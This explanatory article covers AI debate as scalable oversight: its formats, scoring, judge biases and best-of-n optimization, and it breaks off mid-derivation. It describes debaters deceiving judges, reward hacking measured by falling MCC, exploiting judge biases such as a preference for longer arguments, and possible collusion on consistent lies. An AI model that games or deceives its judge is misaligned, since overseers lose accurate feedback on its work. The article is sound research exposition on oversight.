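# Best-of-n selection, critique-and-refinement and reinforcement learning as ways to optimize AI debaters

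## Debate, its judge and the three ways to strengthen a debater

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to give accurate feedback on AI systems' work that supervisors cannot check unaided. Two language models, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, and the judge picks a winner. The judge can be a person or another model, and it usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. How well debate works depends partly on how well the debaters argue. Developers can improve them by sampling many arguments and keeping the best, by revising drafts, or by training the model on its wins and losses.

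### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

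"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees this one line of argument rather than a full list of points for and against each place. That is enough if both agents are strong, because an agent with a better objection would have used it.

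A mathematical example shows more clearly how debate can expose a lie. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number x and how many are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be too. Bob names the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved a more general result. With perfect play and a judge limited to computations of modest (polynomial) length, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. A judge who checks a single unopposed answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to match the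 result.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Copies of a model debate each other, the verdict supplies the reward, and the model improves by self-play, much as Go programs do. They noted that after training, the agents can simply state their answers without debating. The model is meant to answer honestly even without an opponent, because dishonest answers lost during training.

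Debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later gave it theoretical support under idealized conditions, describing formal debate protocols in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. However, the judge in that result is a mathematical procedure, so it lacks a human reader's prejudices and a language model's bias toward long, confident prose.

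Debate training rewards winning, and nothing in the game measures truth directly. If a judge has a systematic weakness, training will reward the debater that exploits it. Irving and colleagues raised this concern and considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test of honesty to base the reward on, so the agents could collude on consistent lies. They also described a possible training cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies, then one starts lying again and wins for a while. When asked about manipulation after his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael said that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out, helped by rules of good faith that the judge enforces. That answer is reasonable, but it mostly restates the hope that the other debater will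 catch manipulation and does little to remove the concern.

### Assigned answers, critics and consultants

Experimenters have turned the proposal into several formats, and the differences affect how to interpret their results. In one example, the question is what Russell, a character in a short story, fears most. The correct answer is "being lost and alone", and one of the wrong options is "losing his mind".

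In an assigned-answer debate, the experimenters give each model an answer to defend, for example "being lost and alone" for one and "losing his mind" for the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates of this kind in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote arguments of at most 150 words. One debater always defends a false answer, unlike in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, where agents choose their own answers and nobody has to lie. Irving and colleagues did assign the roles of honest player and liar in the experiments they discussed. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, a model trained to play well would become honest.

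A proposer–critic debate starts from an answer that a model has produced itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this format for mathematics (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge's verdict is the reward). Alice, the proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Bob, the critic, writes a critique of it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward, r, is the fraction of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Bob therefore receives more when the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it is correct.

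Because the proposer chooses its own answers, they can get better or worse over training, so studies of this format can report proposer accuracy. Studies in which the experimenters assign the answers mostly report win rate and judge accuracy.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. A single model argues that Russell most fears losing his mind, and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this baseline as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell true from false, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, and consultancy makes that failure explicit by having the model argue for wrong answers.

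Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Beating a judge who answers alone is a harder test. Their experiments also included open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, and open debate, in which one of the two debaters argues for the answer that the model itself would give.

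### A story the judge cannot see

The question about Russell comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the reading task behind much of the experimental work on debate. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers read a whole text before writing questions about it. Five annotators then had 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the text or search it for keywords, and three to five others answered with no time limit. The questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong make up the HARD subset, about half of the total. In a separate check, readers with no time limit answered 89.1% of a HARD sample correctly.

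Debate experiments mostly use HARD questions about old science-fiction stories. The experimenters keep the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, give the story to the debaters and withhold it from the judge. A judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of debates in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident. The debaters may quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match it word for word. Khan and colleagues observed that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

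QuALITY creates an information gap because the debaters have read something that the judge has not. Irving and colleagues recommended using such a gap in 2018, when models were still weaker than people at most tasks, to replace "thinks better" with "knows more". In their own small experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% on pixels from a debate.

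Debate is ultimately meant for situations that look more like an ability gap, in which the judge has all the same material as the debater but is worse at reasoning about it. On QuALITY, a debater can close much of the gap by quoting the right passage, because the judge can often interpret it about as well as the debater can. When a judge has a whole proof but cannot follow it, only an argument simple enough for that judge to follow will help. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat the unaided judge on reading tasks with a hidden article, but gave little or no advantage on mathematics, logic and science tasks where nothing was hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect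 ones.

Researchers can set up an ability gap by pairing models of different sizes. The 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. A larger model played both debaters, starting slightly below that level and soon passing it in training. Success on QuALITY is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that debate can bridge an ability gap.

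### Why the debaters have to be strong

Michael and colleagues had people, mostly competitive debaters from New York University, debate QuALITY questions before human judges who had not read the stories. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the difference disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The transcripts suggest that this happened because GPT-4 was a poor debater, rather than because debate fails with AI systems. It quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and judges rated it much lower at engaging with its opponent's arguments. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who did better against GPT-4 consultants that argued for the wrong answer (87%) than against those that argued for the right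 one (74%). An opponent is supposed to protect the judge from skilled deception, and GPT-4 produced little of it, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether debate works.

Good results with middling debaters can also mislead. A judge may do well only because the dishonest side hasn't yet found the arguments that would fool it, a possibility Michael and colleagues raised about their own human debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, so more skill on that side should help. But a stronger model is also better at arguing dishonestly, so the effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more. The theory doesn't settle this for partly trained models because, as Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024, its guarantees apply only to debaters whose training against the judge has converged. Using debate for training will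 optimize debaters heavily against the judge anyway, so it seems much better to find out beforehand how that affects the judge's decisions.

### Selecting, revising and training

Best-of-n selection chooses among a model's outputs without changing the model. The debater writes n versions of its next argument, a preference model estimates how persuasive the judge would find each one, and only the top-rated version enters the debate. In their main comparison of debate with consultancy, Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions per argument and used GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to predict the judge's reaction, as the preference model. Selection can only find arguments that the model already produces occasionally, and every turn of the debate requires generating and scoring n drafts.

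Critique-and-refinement revises a draft instead of choosing from a pool of finished arguments. In Khan and colleagues' version, another model writes several critiques of the draft, a preference model scores them for helpfulness, and the debater rewrites its argument in response to the highest-scoring one. The rewrite can add a point or quotation that the draft lacked, but it can also make the argument worse if the critique is bad or the debater responds to it poorly.

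Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model argues against copies of itself, and training on the judge's reactions makes the more successful arguments more likely. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned a Llama model this way using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single model as proposer and critic at the same time.

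Reinforcement learning is the closest of the three methods to what Irving and colleagues had in mind, and best-of-n selection is often a cheaper substitute for it. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* described early debaters at Anthropic that were optimized with both methods against the same judge model. A trained debater needs only one draft per argument, and over many updates it can learn tactics that the original model would almost never have sampled. Some of these tactics may be better arguments, but others may be tricks that work on one particular judge. In the 2026 experiments, the judge stayed frozen while the debaters kept learning.

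## Preparing the judge and the score that debaters will be optimized for

Best-of-n selection, critique-and-refinement and reinforcement learning all require a numerical score for how good an argument is. Setting up any of them therefore starts with the judge and deciding how to convert its response into that score.

The simplest score is a single verdict, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which takes one call to the judge. But it can't rank two drafts that both win, and a judge model may return different verdicts on the same transcript across runs, so a weak argument sometimes gets a 1 by chance.

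### Turning a verdict into a score

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, and Khan and colleagues used these probabilities as a finer score. They showed their preference model the debate so far with a candidate argument added, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". The score was the log probability of the debater's own letter. Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's next argument didn't exist yet, and they used a stock sentence claiming that the opponent was wrong in its place.

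In one debate about whether a story's narrator regards a man called Gorb as a hero, two drafts for the same side received log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of about 99.98% and 95%. Both drafts would have won if the model had given only a verdict, so only the log-probability shows which one it rated higher.

The drawback is that the model must give its verdict in its first token, before it can reason about the arguments. The probabilities are also unreliable. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident, sometimes assigning more than 98% probability to a verdict that it reversed when they swapped the two answers. This matters less for choosing among drafts, which depends only on their ranking, than for rewards, whose size affects what the debater learns.

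Repeated votes let the judge reason before each verdict. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes in 2026, which gives a score with nine possible values but takes eight times as much compute as a single verdict. The score is still noisy. If a judge would side with the proposer 75% of the time, the average of eight independent votes has a standard error of about 0.15, so scores of 0.625 and 0.875 are both unsurprising. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all eight votes share.

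A majority vote can be enough for final verdicts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason and vote three times on each debate, which raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. More votes didn't help further. But a majority vote is awkward for choosing among drafts because it discards the margin, so drafts can tie as they do with a single verdict.

### Win rate and Elo rating

In an assigned-answer debate, a debater's win rate is the fraction of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran each match twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and averaged the results. For example, a debater that wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 40% with the other has a win rate of 55%, so it is more persuasive than its opponent. Calculating the win rate doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

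A win rate only describes one pair of debaters. To compare many, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give a predicted win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimized the squared error between these predictions and the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so the team set the rating of the unoptimized Claude 2.1 to zero. Calculating Elo ratings doesn't require knowing the correct answers either, but the ratings depend on the judge, and a different judge can produce a different ranking.

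If a model debates a copy of itself and the two then swap the answers they defend, its win rate across both debates is 50%, however much it has improved. To measure progress in self-play, an experimenter needs a fixed opponent, such as an earlier version of the model.

With an answer key, each debater can have two ratings, one for defending correct answers (E^C) and one for defending incorrect answers (E^I). The chance that debater 1 wins with the correct answer against debater 2 is then

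1 / (1 + 10^((E₂^I − E₁^C)/400)).

If the two debaters are copies of one model, the gap between the model's correct and incorrect ratings determines the judge's expected accuracy. If the correct rating is 100 points higher, the judge should be right about 64% of the time. If optimization raises both ratings by 100 points, the model becomes more persuasive but the judge's expected accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if the model improves more at defending correct answers than at defending incorrect ones.

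### Measures that need correct answers

Judge accuracy, proposer accuracy and the two measures below all require an answer key, at least for a test set. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy on debates between copies of the same model, so that neither side had the stronger debater. For consultancy, they averaged the judge's accuracy over consultants defending the correct answer and those defending the incorrect one.

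Khan and colleagues advise against tuning debaters directly for judge accuracy, even when an answer key is available, because their models often conceded when they had to defend an incorrect answer. If a model conceded every time this happened, the judge would always be right without having learned to resist a good argument for a false answer. Conceding lowers a debater's win rate, so tuning for win rate or Elo discourages it.

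Kenton and colleagues measured proposer accuracy by comparing the final answer of each mathematical solution with a reference answer, so a correct answer counted even if the reasoning behind it was faulty.

Judge accuracy can be misleading in proposer–critic debates. Suppose the proposer is right on 75 of 100 problems. A judge that accepts everything has 75% accuracy and has detected nothing. Another judge accepts 65 of the 75 correct answers and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 80%, which looks only slightly better. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates them more clearly:

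MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP counts correct answers that the judge accepts, TN incorrect answers that it rejects, FP incorrect answers that it accepts and FN correct answers that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The second judge scores (65 × 15 − 10 × 10) / 1,875, or about 0.47. For the first judge the formula divides zero by zero, which is conventionally counted as 0. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking. The MCC falls when a proposer learns to get wrong answers accepted or when a critic learns to get correct ones rejected.

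Performance gap recovered puts a result on a scale between a lower baseline and an upper bound:

(protocol − baseline) / (upper bound − baseline)

In the main comparison by Khan and colleagues, the naive judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, was right 48% of the time. Accuracy was 76% with debate and 92.5% for an expert judge that could read the story. Debate therefore recovered (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 28 / 44.5, or about 63%, of the gap between the naive and expert judges. On a larger set of 400 questions, they reported about 60%.

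These percentages are comparable only if both ends of the scale are the same. Kenton and colleagues reported 45% in 2026, but their scale measured proposer accuracy and ran from ordinary RLAIF at the bottom to reinforcement learning from an answer checker at the top. The two ends were less than 5 points apart, so a one-point error in either would change the percentage considerably.

The answer key may contain mistakes. Elasky and colleagues used language models to review the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark, and the models flagged problems in 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test passed only code that returned nine. In the team's earlier experiments on the benchmark, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. They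 traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests.

### Biases of model judges

Khan and colleagues found that their judges had several preferences unrelated to the truth. To test the effect of length, they told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a small tournament over 291 questions. The longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings. Length had already confused their early results because critique-and-refinement tended to lengthen arguments, so they couldn't tell whether its higher win rate came from better content.

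They responded with strict word limits. The prompt asked for 100 words per argument, and the software rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Models often missed the target, so the software generated three candidates for every argument and truncated overlong ones if too few were valid. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as debaters, which kept the total length of the transcripts equal. Kenton and colleagues also needed word limits for reinforcement learning.

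The same arguments could also produce a different verdict when the answers labelled A and B changed places, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was especially prone to this. The remedy is to judge every transcript twice, once in each order, and average the results. The win rate uses a different swap, in which the debaters exchange answers and have to write new arguments. Reusing the same transcript only works if the debaters never mention their letters or names. Khan and colleagues left both out of the debaters' prompts.

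The most worrying bias was that, with the first judge prompts, the marks showing which quotations were verified had almost no effect on the judge. When Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the marks and tell the judge to rely only on verified quotations. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when they relabelled the incorrect debater's quotations and low when they relabelled the correct debater's, as it should be if the judge relies on the marks. A verified quotation can still mislead if it is taken out of context.

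These remedies deal with biases that someone has noticed. To find others, an experimenter can keep a held-out judge, one not used to select or train the debaters. If the win rate rises with the original judge but not with the held-out one, the debaters have probably learned something that works only on the original judge. Khan and colleagues selected arguments with GPT-4-Turbo, then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates. Judge accuracy was still higher when the debaters were stronger.

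Another language model may share the first one's bias toward long arguments, though, so some human judging is worthwhile. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two weaker debaters whose Elo ratings with model judges were 139 points apart. The humans did about equally well with both, which suggests that human and model judges respond to different features of an argument.

A few worked examples can also improve a judge. When Khan and colleagues put up to four past debates with their correct verdicts into the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from debates between people. Training it to output only the correct letter improved it, while training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

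### Checking that a critic helps before optimizing it

A well-prepared judge may still gain nothing from debate. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured cells. The judge could see each problem in full. A model stronger than the judge played both proposer and critic, and the critic was free to agree with the proposed solution.

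They compared four formats, using the same proposed solutions wherever possible. The judge saw the solution alone, with the proposer's defence (consultancy), with the critic's opening statement, or with a full debate including rebuttals. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems.

The scores below are macro-F1, another measure that needs an answer key. The F1 score for correct solutions is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the F1 score for incorrect ones is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), and macro-F1 is their average. Like the MCC, it penalizes a judge that accepts everything.

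| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
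| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge that saw only the solution did as well as the judge that saw the full debate, so debate beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse. The solution-only judge is the more relevant baseline for using verdicts as rewards, because an ordinary RLAIF judge sees only the solution.

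On code and logic, the two pairings where debate brought no gain were the ones where the critic was little or no better than the unaided judge as a classifier. The critic was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points better for the smaller Qwen models. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious predictor did not distinguish the pairings that gained from those that didn't.

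The gains came mostly from the judge rejecting bad answers. With the larger Qwen models, the judge endorsed an incorrect solution on 16.0% of the code problems in consultancy and on 8.7% in debate.

Elasky and colleagues add the further condition that the judge must check the critic's claims. An automated review of the transcripts found that the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. The larger Qwen judge checked in nearly all of them. The evidence for this condition is weaker, since the reviewer was itself a language model and nobody compared its labels with human ones. It is also hard to reconcile with a result in the follow-up post, where the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it should catch that it did catch) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of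 that drop is expected because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the code and logic pairings where debate helped. Verdicts were the same with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems, and in mathematics the smaller Qwen models scored 5 points lower with rebuttals. These results apply to judging finished answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round during reinforcement learning could compensate for a weaker judge.

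Part of debate's apparent benefit can come from a badly prepared judge. When Elasky and colleagues removed some instructions telling the larger Qwen judge to be sceptical, its consultancy score on code rose and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Keeping the original prompt but using a judge as large as the debaters reduced the advantage to 3.3 points. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

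A commenter on the follow-up post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy judges return the verdict "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain about one point of the 14-point gap for the larger Qwen models on code, and plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win, so the experiment is more like giving a grader an assistant than like adversarial debate. A critic rewarded for getting answers rejected might behave quite differently.

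The experiment is still a useful model for a test to run before optimizing anything. Elasky and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample of the intended tasks. The experimenter has the judge and the critic classify the proposed answers separately, then gives the judge the critic's opening statement to see whether the judge's verdicts improve. For the 976 code problems, generating the critic's openings and the resulting verdicts cost about $21 with the larger Qwen models, not counting the proposed solutions, which were already available.

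The test needs a large enough sample. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's gain ran from 6 to 23 points, whereas there were enough code problems to detect gains of 3 to 5 points reliably. The rule is also based on only five pairings. A failed test doesn't rule out training, since training might produce the better critic that was missing. But the debaters would at first learn from verdicts no more accurate than the judge could have reached alone.

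## Best-of-n: sampling many arguments and keeping the judge's favourite

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a judge's score. Khan and colleagues applied it to each debater without using the argument its opponent was writing in the same round.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose a debater is defending "being lost and alone" as the answer to the question about Russell, and n is 4. A turn then goes as follows.

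1. The debater reads the story, the question and the debate so far, and writes 12 drafts, three for each of the four it needs. Every draft consists of private notes and an argument, and only the argument goes any further.
2. The software applies the usual word limits and passes on four arguments.
3. It marks each quotation as verified or unverified, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation.
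4. It adds each argument to a separate copy of the transcript, with a placeholder for the opponent's argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
5. A preference model that has not read the story scores each argument by the log probability of the debater's own letter. If that letter is not among the model's five likeliest tokens, the argument scores −100, which in practice rules it out.
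6. The argument with the highest score enters the debate, and the software discards the others.

If the preference model gives the four arguments probabilities of 62%, 74%, 81% and 93%, the judge sees only the one with 93%. The opponent goes through the same steps at the same time. Both selected arguments then appear in the transcript, and the next round begins.

Withholding the story from the preference model matters because the aim is to simulate optimization against the judge. A scorer with access to the story could reject false arguments that the judge would have believed. The debaters would then look more honest than selection based on the judge's reactions could make them.

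The placeholder is a cruder choice. Because it contains no arguments, a draft gets no credit for anticipating a good reply, and a draft that an obvious objection would defeat can still rank first. The debater can address the objection only in the next round, after it sees what the opponent wrote.

### Choosing n, the temperature and the scorer

The benefit of each extra draft shrinks quickly. Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all n drafts score below some value x is xⁿ, so the expected score of the best one is

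∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1).

That is 0.50 for a single draft, 0.80 for n = 4, 0.94 for n = 16 and 0.97 for n = 32. Going from 1 draft to 4 adds 0.30, while doubling from 16 to 32 adds another 0.03.

The formula still holds for ranks even though real scores are not spread evenly. On average, the best of 16 drafts beats about 94% of what the model would write for that turn. How much more persuasive it is depends on how much the drafts differ. If they all make the same point with the same quotation, choosing among them achieves little.

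The chance of sampling a rare argument also depends on n. If one draft in 20 contains the decisive quotation, a batch of 16 includes it at least once 56% of the time. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is 1.6%. Even then, a draft with the quotation is selected only if the preference model scores it above the others.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is, determines how much the drafts differ. The drafts are almost identical when it is near zero, and many are poor when it is too high. Khan and colleagues used 0.4 for single drafts, 0.8 for n from 2 to 16, and 1.0 for n = 32. They had tried different temperatures in small tournaments of four debaters, where 0.8 worked well for every n.

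Elo and judge accuracy both rose most when the preference model was the same model as the judge. When GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, selected the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' strength. A preference model that matches the judge is better at predicting the judge's decisions, but these include mistaken ones.

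### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many different strengths to test whether more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. They made 20 debaters from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) by varying n from 1 to 32. Some debaters used critique-and-refinement instead of best-of-n or along with it, and these gained less.

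The tournament used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records and avoids rematches. It ended after four rounds and 40 matches, whereas pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190. In each match, the debaters argued both sides of 291 QuALITY questions. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts.

Some matches compare different values of n for the same model, and others compare different models. The table gives the first debater's win rate with each judge.

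| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, n = 16 against n = 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, n = 4 against n = 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, n = 16 against n = 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, n = 16 against n = 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, n = 16 against n = 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
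| GPT-4-Turbo, n = 16 against n = 32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, n = 1 against Claude 2.1, n = 1 | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| Claude 2.1, n = 1 against GPT-3.5-Turbo, n = 16 | 57.7% | 50.3% | 47.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest model, gained the most. Choosing among its own drafts was enough to give it a 77.4% win rate, which corresponds to a lead of about 214 Elo points. Its drafts presumably varied more in quality, so there were more bad ones to discard.

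Khan and colleagues reported that GPT-4-Turbo's gains from more drafts plateaued beyond n = 16, and suggested that the higher temperature at n = 32 might have made the drafts too diverse. That may have contributed, but n = 8 and n = 16 used the same temperature and were already practically tied. With 291 questions, a win rate has a standard error of 2 or 3 percentage points, so the tournament is too imprecise to show a difference between 8, 16 and 32 drafts. Diminishing returns would be enough to explain the plateau.

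After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judge accuracy correlated strongly with Elo rating, so judges were more often right when both sides were more persuasive. Every model earned a higher rating when defending correct answers than when defending incorrect ones, and accuracy rose because this gap was wider for the stronger debaters.

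Selection didn't favour the debater with the incorrect answer, which is a little surprising because that debater had more bad arguments to discard. Khan and colleagues found that, among the 16 scores within a turn, it had a larger gap between its best and worst drafts than the honest debater did. But an already strong honest argument can gain more Elo from a smaller improvement in its score, because Elo measures odds, and near the top of the scale a small change in probability is a large change in odds. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about five, whereas going from 20% to 40% multiplies them by less than three.

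### Results with human judges

For the main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with n = 16 for all debaters and consultants, on 47 questions. Besides the model judge, they recruited 21 human judges, who gave 953 verdicts.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human figure for judging without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could answer the same question twice. The comparison is therefore less exact than it looks in the table, but a 28-point difference is too large to come from the choice of questions alone.

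Human judges were also better at knowing when they were right. With fixed debate transcripts, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and on those the judges were right 94% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not affect accuracy.

Khan and colleagues read all the transcripts of debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. Best-of-n can help with this only if at least one of the drafts includes that sentence.

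The human results are weaker evidence about best-of-n than about debate in general. Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran several smaller ones with different prompts, models and values of n. In the first, an earlier version of GPT-4 debated without any selection. Human accuracy on fixed debate transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% in all of these experiments and the main one, and debate beat consultancy whenever they compared the two. The questions differed each time, so a small effect of n could easily have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests a large one.

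This also makes it harder to attribute the difference from Michael and colleagues' results to selection. Their human judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies, but better prompts are at least as plausible an explanation for the difference.

Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on people, Claude 2.1 with n = 4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with n = 16. Human accuracy was clearly lower with them than with GPT-4-Turbo. Both were different models from GPT-4-Turbo, so the comparison can't separate the effect of n from that of the model.

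### More persuasive consultants made the judge worse

Khan and colleagues also applied best-of-n to consultants, with the opposite result. As n rose, consultants won more often and the judge's accuracy fell.

Part of this follows from how consultancy works. Let c be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with a consultant defending the correct answer, and i the share in which it agrees with one defending the incorrect answer. Then

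win rate = (c + i) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − i) / 2.

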